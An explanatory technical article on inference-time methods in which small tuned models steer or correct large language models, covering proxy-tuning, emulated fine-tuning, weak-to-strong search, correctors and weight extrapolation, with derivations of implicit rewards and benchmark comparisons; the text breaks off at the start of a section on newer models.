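# Inference-time methods in which small models steer or correct large language models

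## How a small model can change what a large model says

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers usually change its behaviour by tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers. This alters the weights, the numbers that make up the network. Since about 2021 researchers have also tried leaving the large model's weights unchanged and tuning a much smaller model, which they use to change the large model's output during generation or just after it. Running a trained model is called inference, so these are inference-time methods.

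### From scores to words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three changes nothing, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e, about 2.7. A small nudge to the scores can therefore change which word comes next.

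The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2025) write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and one can score a partial answer as easily as a complete one.

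### Pretraining, tuning and KL divergence

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. The resulting untuned model, often called a base model, holds a great deal of information but only continues the text it receives, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Xiao and Zhu say this usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if the quality is high.

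Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same question, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

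Both methods hold the tuned model close to its starting point, and both measure closeness by KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the tuned model's distribution over possible answers y, and q is the starting model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as p gives more probability to answers that have little under q. If q gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

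### Origins and motives

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments (the "expert") and another on toxic comments (the "anti-expert"). At every token they added the expert's logits to those of the model they were steering, and subtracted the anti-expert's:

new logits = original logits + λ × (expert's logits − anti-expert's logits)

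The number λ is the steering strength. Before adding anything, the method discards all tokens that the original model considers unlikely, so the two guides can only rerank the plausible ones.

Small guides reduced toxicity about as well as large ones. The team steered GPT-2 Large with guides of three sizes, with λ set to 2. Without steering, 52% of harmless prompts led to at least one continuation in 25 attempts that an automatic classifier judged toxic. Guides built from the smallest GPT-2 cut this to 12%, and guides as big as the steered model cut it to 13%. Larger guides did slightly less harm to fluency. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, rose from 25 to 38 with the smallest guides and to 32 with the largest.

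A year later Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, improved a large model's text without any tuning. They observed that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones. So they scored each candidate token by its log-probability under a large model (for example, one with 13 billion parameters) minus its log-probability under a small one (125 million). Used alone, this score can rank implausible tokens too highly. In one example, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, so the subtraction ranked it above the correct answer, "1961". To prevent this, they considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token.

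The two ideas met in proxy-tuning, the method of Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. It takes a small pair, meaning one small model before and after tuning, and computes

large model's logits + small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits.

Grouping the last two terms gives DExperts, which adds the effect of tuning to the large model. The same sum can also be grouped by its first and third terms, as the small tuned model plus a contrast between large and small, as in contrastive decoding. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (September 2026) still traces small-model guidance back to contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning.

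One reason to steer a large model with a small one is to avoid tuning the large model itself. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with such tuning: it costs a lot, it can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, and outsiders can't do it when the owner keeps the weights private. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model of 7 billion parameters with tuning one of 70 billion, and reports that tuning the large model takes 11.25 times the training resources with DPO and 22.5 times with RLHF. The cost argument is weaker than those figures suggest because, as the survey acknowledges, adapter methods have made tuning much cheaper by training only a small add-on to the large model. However, adapters don't solve the problem of private weights.

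Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that one pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, can steer any number of large models without further training. Often the pair doesn't need to be trained either, because many developers publish both versions of their small models. The researchers add that people want different things from a model, and no one is going to train a new large model for each person.

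A more ambitious reason for pairing weak models with strong ones dates from December 2023. RLHF works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but a superhuman model might write a million lines of code that no human can properly judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, proposed to investigate this problem by analogy, with a small model standing in for the human supervisors. The question was whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included, would merely copy its teacher or surpass it. This training-time approach changes the strong model's weights, whereas steering leaves them fixed, but the papers on proxy-tuning and weak-to-strong search both describe their results as instances of weak-to-strong generalization.

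### Where a small model can act

A small model can alter a large model's output at four points, which differ in how much of the large model its owner has to expose.

| Where the small model acts | What the user needs from the large model | Same vocabulary needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token scores | Logits for the whole vocabulary, at every step | Yes |
| Choice among continuations | Several samples that continue a partial answer | No |
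| Opening words | Probabilities of the drafted words, and a continuation from them | No |
| Finished answer | The text of the answer | No |

**Next-token scores.** Proxy-tuning belongs here, and so does emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) described in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large untuned model favours correct facts but does not stick to the question, so it gives weight to his year of birth as well as to the city. The small tuned model answers with a place but cannot tell which place is right. With invented probabilities, the arithmetic goes like this:

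| | "1955" | "Paris" | "Boston" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Large model, steered (λ = 1) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Tuning divided the small model's probability for "1955" by 25 and roughly doubled its probability for each city. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these factors and rescaling them to sum to one gives "Paris" the highest probability by a wide margin, although neither small model rated it more likely than "Boston".

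Each token takes one run of the large model and two of small ones, which adds little computation if the small models are much smaller. The main obstacle is that the method needs the large model's logits. The DExperts team could steer GPT-3 because the API they used returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which was enough. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API returned only the top five and could not continue a partly written answer. They could therefore steer only one token, so they tested the method on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. The models must share a vocabulary because the method adds their scores token by token, but they need not come from the same family.

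**Choice among continuations.** In weak-to-strong search, the software samples several short continuations of the answer so far from the large model, which generates text as it normally would. It scores each continuation by the log-probability the small tuned model gives it minus the log-probability the small untuned model gives it. It keeps the continuation with the highest score and samples again from there. Under the tuning method's assumptions, this difference works as a reward. Since the two small models read ordinary text, Zhou and colleagues can convert the large model's tokens into words and split them again using the small models' own vocabulary. If an interface returns only complete answers, the software can still use a cruder version, sampling several whole answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In both versions, the small models can only select from text the large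 model produces.

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed in *Well Begun is Half Done* that an untuned model has the most difficulty with the start of a well-aligned answer. In their method, a small tuned model drafts the answer, and the large model checks the draft by computing the probability of each drafted token. Once the geometric mean of these probabilities over a window of six tokens reaches 0.8, the large model writes the rest. The check needs only the probabilities of the drafted tokens, not full logits, but a text-only interface doesn't provide even those. The method uses a single tuned model, without an untuned version of it. A 3-billion-parameter drafter built on Llama also worked for a large Gemma model, which has a different vocabulary.

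The least demanding approach is to revise the large model's answer after it is finished. A small model trained as a corrector takes the question and the answer and writes a revised answer, which is the only text the user reads. Ji and colleagues trained theirs on triples of a question, an original answer and an improved answer. The improved answers came from GPT-4, a large Llama model and human annotators. Answers that were already good were left unchanged, so the corrector also learned when to copy. After one round of training, they used the same corrector on answers from 11 different models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are private.

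### The odd one out: weight extrapolation

Weight extrapolation often appears alongside these methods under the weak-to-strong label, but it works quite differently. The procedure in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), called ExPO, takes two checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. One copy has had more alignment training than the other. ExPO then moves the weights further in the direction that this training had already taken them:

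new weights = more aligned weights + α × (more aligned weights − less aligned weights)

The method requires no training. The user tries a few values of α and keeps the best. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this search takes one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Both checkpoints must be the same size so that one can be subtracted from the other weight by weight, and "weak" here means less aligned. The method changes the weights before decoding begins, and the new model then generates text without a helper model. Because it needs access to the weights, it can't be used on a model available only through its owner's interface.

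## Why the difference between two small models can serve as a reward

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that proxy-tuning uses the change that tuning made to a small model's logits in place of the unknown change that tuning would make to the large model's. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify this substitution. The usual justification comes from reinforcement learning. It treats the difference in log-probability between the tuned and untuned small models as a reward, and derives what the large model would do if it were tuned to maximise that reward. This argument covers steering by next-token scores and choosing among continuations. Correctors don't rely on it, and weight extrapolation relies on a separate, first-order argument about weights.

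### From a reward to a tuned model and back

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives to answer y when the question is x, and r(x, y) for the reward of that answer. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over the answers π produces − β × KL(π ‖ π_untuned)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the untuned model. To find the best π, divide everything by β and write the KL divergence as an average of logarithms. The objective becomes the average, over π's answers, of

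r(x, y)/β + log π_untuned(y | x) − log π(y | x)

The first two terms together are the logarithm of π_untuned(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Up to a constant, then, the objective is minus the KL divergence between π and that product, once the product has a total of one. That divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the optimum is

π_tuned(y | x) = π_untuned(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

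where Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of π_untuned(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. If the untuned model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimum for β = 1 gives the better answer 0.73. Halving β raises this to 0.88.

Taking logarithms turns the formula round and expresses the reward through the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π_tuned(y | x) / π_untuned(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

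Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer and can't change their ranking.

This derivation assumed that the model was tuned by reinforcement learning, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that the result holds for any tuned model, whatever the tuning method. Suppose we define the model's reward as β log(π_tuned/π_untuned). When we substitute this reward into the formula for the optimum, the untuned model cancels and Z(x) equals one, leaving the tuned model itself. Every tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, called its implicit reward.

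The result is exact, but it doesn't show that the reward is a good one, because it holds equally for a model tuned on nonsense, whose implicit reward favours nonsense. The implicit reward reflects human preferences more directly when the small model was trained with DPO, because DPO fits this same log-probability difference to people's choices between answers. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the derivation to small models trained to reason at length, whose implicit reward favours the habits of long reasoning.

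### Swapping in the large model

Once the reward is a formula, one can apply it to any text, including text by another model. Zhou and colleagues spell out the step that makes steering possible: the untuned model inside the reward need not be the model to which the KL penalty ties the result. Tie the result to the large model instead, and the optimum becomes

π_steered(y | x) ∝ π_large(y | x) × [π_small-tuned(y | x) / π_small-untuned(y | x)]^λ

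The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the total is one". The exponent λ is the steering strength, which equals the β used to tune the small model divided by the β that penalizes the result for moving away from the large model. With λ = 1 the two penalties are equal, and with λ = 2 the second is half the first, so the result can move further from the large model. Taking logarithms and applying the formula one token at a time gives the sum that proxy-tuning computes.

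This example also asks where Yo-Yo Ma was born, but here the small model gives the wrong city a higher probability than the right one. The probabilities are again invented.

| | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "1955" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tuned ÷ untuned | 2.33 | 2.40 | 0.083 |
| Large model × that ratio | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.054 |
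| Steered (λ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The small tuned model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.60, but the steered model gives it only 0.14. Before tuning, the small model already favoured Lyon over Paris by about the same factor. Tuning made it more likely to answer with a place, which raised the probabilities of both cities by almost the same proportion. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the untuned model's therefore removes the earlier mistaken preference for Lyon.

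The result changes if the small untuned model instead assigns 0.35 to "Paris", 0.05 to "Lyon" and 0.60 to "1955", while the large model and the small tuned model stay the same. In this case, tuning shifted the small model from the right city to the wrong one. The ratios become 1, 12 and 0.083, and the steered probabilities become 0.31, 0.63 and 0.06, so "Lyon" is now the most likely answer. Steering passes on whatever tuning changed in the small model, including any errors it introduced.

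Adjusting λ doesn't separate the good lesson from the bad one. In the second case, λ = 0.5 gives "Paris" the highest probability again, at 0.45, but raises "1955" to 0.28. With λ = 2, "1955" falls to almost zero, but "Lyon" rises to 0.96.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Since log-probabilities add up token by token, the reward splits into one term per token:

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log [π_tuned(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_untuned(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)] + β log Z(x)

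Any method that chooses between half-written answers needs a reward it can compute before the answers are finished. The original reward is available only at the end, because people compare whole answers. The formula gives a running total from the first token onwards, though that total doesn't necessarily predict the final one.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that this particular total does carry information about the end. They treat writing as a series of decisions, one per token, and use the Bellman equation, which relates the prospects at one step to the prospects at the next. When the reward comes only at the end, there is a shorter route. The tuned model's probability of an opening is the combined probability of all the answers that begin with it. By the formula for the optimum, each of those answers has its untuned probability times exp(r/β)/Z(x). Divide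 by the untuned model's probability of the opening, take the logarithm and multiply by β, and the result is

β log [π_tuned(opening | x) / π_untuned(opening | x)] = V(opening) − V(x)

Here V, the value of a partial text, is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the untuned model might finish the text, weighted by their probability. V(x) is the value before the answer begins, and the value of a complete answer is its reward. Each token's term is the change in value from adding that token, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving the reward minus V(x).

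Suppose β = 1 and the untuned model opens its answers with A or B equally often. Half of the answers that open with A are good (reward 1) and half are bad (reward 0). All of the answers that open with B are bad. The average of exp(r) is 1.86 after A, 1 after B and 1.43 overall. The tuned model therefore chooses A with probability 0.65, and the running total after A is log(0.65/0.5), about 0.26, which is positive before the answer has turned out good or bad. A good ending adds 0.38 and brings the total to 0.64, which equals the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.36.

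The scores of individual tokens need more careful interpretation than an answer's total score. Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors prove that many different token-by-token rewards lead to the same tuned model and the same preferences between answers, since moving credit from a token to its neighbour changes neither. The log-probability difference selects one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. A token's score therefore measures how much the answer's prospects improved at that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the token is right.

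Still, the scores can locate mistakes. The team used DPO to tune a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, using only comparisons between whole summaries. One post was about a job offer of $38,000. When the team changed the salary in the summary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, the tuned model's token scores dropped at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The team only inspected examples and did not measure an error rate.

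The researchers also tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the best of them. For a tuned model, searching for its most probable answer is equivalent to searching for high reward with the KL penalty included. With five partial answers, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 10–15% more often than without search. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. They take this as a sign of over-optimization, in which the search finds answers that score well on the learned reward but aren't better.

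In these experiments, the model that wrote the text and the model that scored it came from the same pair, which is the case the theorem covers. Steering falls outside that case because a small pair scores a large model's text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a partial answer as an average over the continuations of the model that is writing. Choosing one token at a time with that value gives exactly the right distribution over whole answers. When a large model is writing, the value should therefore average over the large model's continuations, but the small pair supplies an average over the small untuned model's.

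The difference in ability between the small and large models could matter most where the large model is most capable. For example, an opening to a proof may lead to the answer only if the writer can manage a hard step. The small model usually fails at that step, so tuning makes it avoid the opening, and its guidance then steers the large model away from a proof it would have completed. Zhou and colleagues concede a related point, that the model they search with may not be able to achieve the value. When they varied the length of the continuations they compared, short ones worked best for making film reviews positive and intermediate ones for summaries. They suggest that the running total is a more reliable guide in the simpler review task.

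### What the argument assumes

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The small tuned model is optimal for its implicit reward | Proved for any pair |
| The running total measures the value of an unfinished answer | Proved for the small untuned model's own continuations |
| Rescaling at every token can replace rescaling over whole answers | An approximation, though exact for a different objective |
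| The small model reached the optimum for the reward its developers intended | Only experiment can check |
| The reward remains accurate on the large model's text | Only experiment can check |

**Rescaling at every token.** The steering formula describes whole answers, and its normaliser sums over all of them. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale at each token, which they say is an approximation. It would be exact for the small pair alone, because multiplying the small untuned model's probabilities by the ratio gives the small tuned model's probabilities, which already add up to one at every step. When the ratio multiplies a large model's probabilities, the results generally don't add up to one. In the first table above they add up to 0.87, and rescaling discards that total.

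The discarded numbers contain information about later tokens. Suppose the large model gives openings A and B equal probability, and the small pair's ratio is 1 for both. The answer ends after one more token, and at that token the products add up to 1.5 after A but only 0.5 after B, because tuning lowered the small model's probabilities for the large model's likely continuations of B. Rescaling over whole answers gives A a probability of 0.75. Rescaling at every token gives it 0.5, because the choice between A and B doesn't take the later sums into account.

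*Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers another defense of the token-by-token formula. It shows that, with λ = 1/β, the formula is the exact optimum of an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each point in the text. This objective ignores how each token affects later ones, so whether the formula also works well for the original objective depends on how much those effects matter.

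In one small experiment, rescaling the probabilities at each token distorted the results a lot. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. Rescaling at each token gave too much weight to endings such as "a great guy", whose words are plausible one by one under either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". The researchers also scored 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for someone who is both a physicist and an author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for probabilities computed over whole answers and 0.090 for those rescaled at each token.

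That paper corrects the error with sequential Monte Carlo. The method generates several answers in parallel, weights each to account for the discarded normalisers, and periodically drops answers with low weights and copies those with high ones. As the number of parallel answers grows, the results converge to the whole-answer distribution. But the correction doesn't always justify the extra computation. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combines next-token scores from several reasoning traces, and a similar correction there mostly changed the wording of the answers and did not change task performance. These experiments show that the error can be serious or trivial, but neither used a pair of small models, so they don't settle which it is for proxy-tuning.

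Small errors in value can also accumulate over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, a, b and c, which the untuned model picks equally often, and a reward that forbids c. The correct sampler picks a and b half the time each. If the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. That is hard to notice in an answer of 100 tokens, but 10,000 tokens will contain about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in this example, the distance from the correct distribution grows at least as fast as the square root of the length until it nears its maximum.

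The paper also proves that errors don't build up in this way if the estimated value is exactly right for some other reward. A small pair meets this condition when the small untuned model generates the text, because the pair's ratio for an opening then equals its average ratio over that model's possible completions. When a large model generates the text, this equality generally fails, so the guarantee no longer applies. The paper proposes an algorithm that sometimes erases tokens and tries again, which stops a broad class of errors from growing with length. It tests the algorithm with learned scorers of partial answers, but not with small pairs.

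**Reaching the optimum.** The implicit reward reflects what the small tuned model actually learned. If the developers wanted to teach honesty but the training taught flattery, the implicit reward is higher for flattery. A proof about the intended reward therefore has to assume that the small model learned it perfectly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*. In their algorithm, the small tuned model drafts tokens, and the software accepts or replaces them by comparing the probabilities that the large model and the small untuned model give them. They prove that the output follows the large model's own RLHF optimum if the small tuned model is at its optimum. The proof also assumes that the products of probabilities and ratios add up to one at each token, but the table showed that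 they don't have to.

According to the paper, the assumption about the small model is hard to verify because nobody knows the true reward. The paper's experiments suggest that the assumption fails. The theory requires an exponent of 1 on the small tuned model's probabilities when the software uses them to replace a rejected token. With a model of 350 million parameters guiding one of 13 billion, the best results came with an exponent below 0.5, which gives the small tuned model much less influence. The small model that guided Llama-3-8B had an implicit reward accuracy of 0.43 on the preference data, where guessing would give about 0.5. Guidance still raised the large model's average gold reward, the score from a separate reward model that stands in for the true goal, from 5.63 to 6.14. Either this accuracy figure is an incomplete measure of the small model's reward, or the improvement has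 a source other than the one in the theorem.

To show that the method approaches the optimum, the team compared it with two public versions of Llama-3-8B that other developers had tuned with DPO and RLHF. These scored 4.85 and 5.62, below the guided model. But the unguided model scored 5.63, higher than either, so the two tuned versions are poor stand-ins for a large model tuned on this reward. A high reward alone also can't identify the optimum, because the optimum balances reward against KL divergence.

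In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the tuned model near text on which the reward is accurate. In steering, the penalty keeps the output near the large model's text instead. If the large model writes in ways that the small one never would, a strong penalty keeps the output close to text on which nobody has tested the small pair's reward. No derivation can show whether the reward is accurate there, because that depends on how the two small models behave on unfamiliar text.

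One failure of this kind occurs when both small models give a token a tiny probability but the ratio between those probabilities is large. If the small tuned model gives the token a probability of one in a million and the small untuned model gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, and at λ = 1 steering multiplies the token's odds by 1,000. Yang and colleagues added a rule that cancels any increase for a token when both small models give it a probability below a threshold, but leaves decreases in place. On programming tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model steered without the rule did worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter tuned guide, but with the rule it did better than the guide. The rule applies only when both small models give a token a low probability, so it doesn't help when the small tuned model is confidently wrong, as it was about Lyon.

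## Adding small-model differences to the large model's scores, tested against direct tuning

The most direct test of whether a small pair's log-probability difference is useful on a large model's text is to steer an untuned large model and see how close it comes to a directly tuned version of the same model. Meta's Llama-2 models suit this test because they come in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with an untuned version and a tuned "Chat" version. The two 7-billion models serve as the small pair, the untuned 70-billion model is steered, and the 70-billion Chat model is the target.

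Two teams ran this kind of test at about the same time. Their methods, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, compute the same sum at every token, with λ = 1 in the main experiments. Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to try to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in tuning. Liu and colleagues wanted a substitute for direct tuning that needed fewer resources, and they tested proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks.

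They also measured success from different starting points. Liu and colleagues start from the large untuned model:

gap closed = (steered score − untuned score) / (directly tuned score − untuned score)

A value of 0% means steering changed nothing, and 100% means it matched direct tuning. Mitchell and colleagues instead set 0% at the small tuned model's performance and keep 100% at the large tuned model's. Their test is usually harder. Anyone who can steer the large model this way already has the small tuned model and could use it alone.

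### Mixing a large pretraining with a small tuning

Emulated fine-tuning can combine model sizes in either direction. Up-scaling adds the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' scores to the large untuned model's scores. Down-scaling adds the large pair's difference to the small untuned model's scores. Down-scaling has no practical use because it requires the large tuned model that up-scaling is meant to avoid training, but it lets researchers compare the effect of larger pretraining with that of larger tuning.

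Mitchell and colleagues built both mixtures from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon model families. The largest Falcon model has 180 billion parameters. They took 256 prompts from a dataset of everyday requests to a chatbot and another 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in the answers and rated their helpfulness by estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

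Scaling up pretraining mostly made the answers more factual, and scaling up tuning mostly made them more helpful. Averaged over model families and datasets, up-scaling captured nearly 70% of the gain in factuality from the small tuned model to the large tuned one, and a smaller part of the gain in helpfulness. This fits the common view that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns from tuning how to use it in an answer.

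Two details of the set-up make the 70% figure less exact than it looks. First, no tuned Llama-1 model was as large as the 65-billion-parameter model being steered, so the comparison used a tuned 33-billion-parameter model instead. Second, GPT-4 judged factuality. The team compared its judgments with those of paid annotators on 100 answers, asking only whether each answer contained any error, and the two agreed on 61%. GPT-4 found an error in about half the answers, so random guessing would have agreed with it about half the time. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that hurried annotators are less reliable judges than GPT-4, but 30 cases is a small sample.

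In the same study, the team also tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, then blended the two score differences in varying proportions during generation. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for help stealing a neighbour's guitar. Blending let the team adjust the balance smoothly without retraining, which direct tuning can't easily do because it fixes the balance in advance. For a given rate of harmful answers, the blends produced more helpful answers with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the 7-billion-parameter one.

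### Taking the 88% apart

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap for Llama-2-70B, using a pair of small models with 7 billion parameters each. That figure is an average over the first five rows below. The remaining rows come from their experiments with small models tuned for programming or for a single task.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Small tuned model alone | Steered 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Gap closed |
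|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| CodexEval, problems solved | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
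| DS-1000, problems solved | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| TriviaQA, tuned for the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM, tuned for the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

(The rounded scores in the first five rows average 87%, a little below the published figure.)

AlpacaFarm is a set of 805 open-ended instructions, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The untuned 70-billion-parameter model wins only 3.7% of the time because it doesn't reliably address the instruction. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements and measures whether it continues with similar ones. Most of the gap on both tests comes from whether the model behaves like an assistant, which the small tuned model already does. By the same formula, the 7-billion-parameter Chat model on its own closes 91% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, all of it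 on ToxiGen, and 76% on average over the five rows. The large model therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the headline figure.

On GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, steering closes only about half the gap between the untuned large model and the directly tuned one. The steered model scores 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for the small tuned model, so some of the large model's ability contributes to the result. But direct tuning reaches 51.8%. The difference between the two small models reflects only what tuning changed in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 70-billion-parameter model evidently gains more from tuning.

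The version of GSM in the last row makes it possible to measure an answer's format separately from its content. Liu and colleagues tuned the small model on about 7,500 worked solutions, all of which put the final answer after four hash marks. The large model had no previous exposure to this convention, yet at least 99.7% of the steered answers followed it. Steering closed 76% of the accuracy gap. On trivia, the steered model scored 62.7%, within half a point of direct tuning. Steering on that task mainly has to make the large model give a short answer, using facts it already contains.

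Steering beats direct tuning only on the written answers to TruthfulQA. The test has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the main score is the share of answers that two trained classifiers judge both true and informative. Steered answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and almost equally informative (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge from pretraining because it changes the model's weights, which steering does not.

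That may be right, but the same results give reasons for doubt. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the directly tuned model scores 68.3% and the steered model 59.2%, which is hard to explain if direct tuning made the model lose knowledge. The small Chat model also beats the large Chat model on written answers, 81.3% to 79.6%. Perhaps tuning the large model gave it a worse way of answering misleading questions, which the small pair didn't pass on. The truthfulness score also partly measures caution. When the team varied the steering strength λ from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising with λ but informativeness peaked at 0.4, and they think stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

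### The same sum from the small model's side

The sum can also be read the other way, as in contrastive decoding:

small tuned model's logits + (large untuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

The same sum can be regrouped so that the small tuned model is the starting point and the bracketed difference is what larger pretraining adds. If the large untuned model gives a word four times the probability that the small untuned one does, the method multiplies the small tuned model's probability for that word by four, then renormalizes. The output is the same, but this grouping makes the small tuned model the natural baseline, and Mitchell and colleagues use it as theirs. Proxy-tuning closes 70% of the gap between that baseline and the directly tuned large model on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. With task tuning, it closes 95% of the gap on TriviaQA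 and 49% on GSM.

On code, adding the contrast between the large and small general models barely improves on the small expert alone. The expert in this experiment was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on general code and then on Python. CodexEval tests the writing of short Python functions, and its score is how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. The expert alone scores 68.9. Adding the contrast between the 70-billion and 7-billion general models raises this to 70.7, while the 70-billion model with the same code training reaches 89.2. On the data-science problems in DS-1000, the contrast makes the expert worse, and a 13-billion model steered the same way scores below the expert on both tests. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that more *general* pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised. In this case, the 7-billion expert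 alone would have produced working code about as well, with much less computation.

As in contrastive decoding, the small-model difference can be very large for a word to which the small untuned model gives almost no probability. Mitchell and colleagues tried removing the difference for words outside the small tuned model's most likely choices. When those choices covered 95% of the probability, factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but when they covered 90%, errors rose to 0.352. In Llama-2, at least, the extreme differences don't seem to have done much harm, and a tight filter removes useful corrections along with bad ones.

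### Do the results hold on newer models?

The untuned versions of Llama-2, released in 2023, followed instructions poorly, so steering could easily improve them a lot. Steering did less well in later tests.

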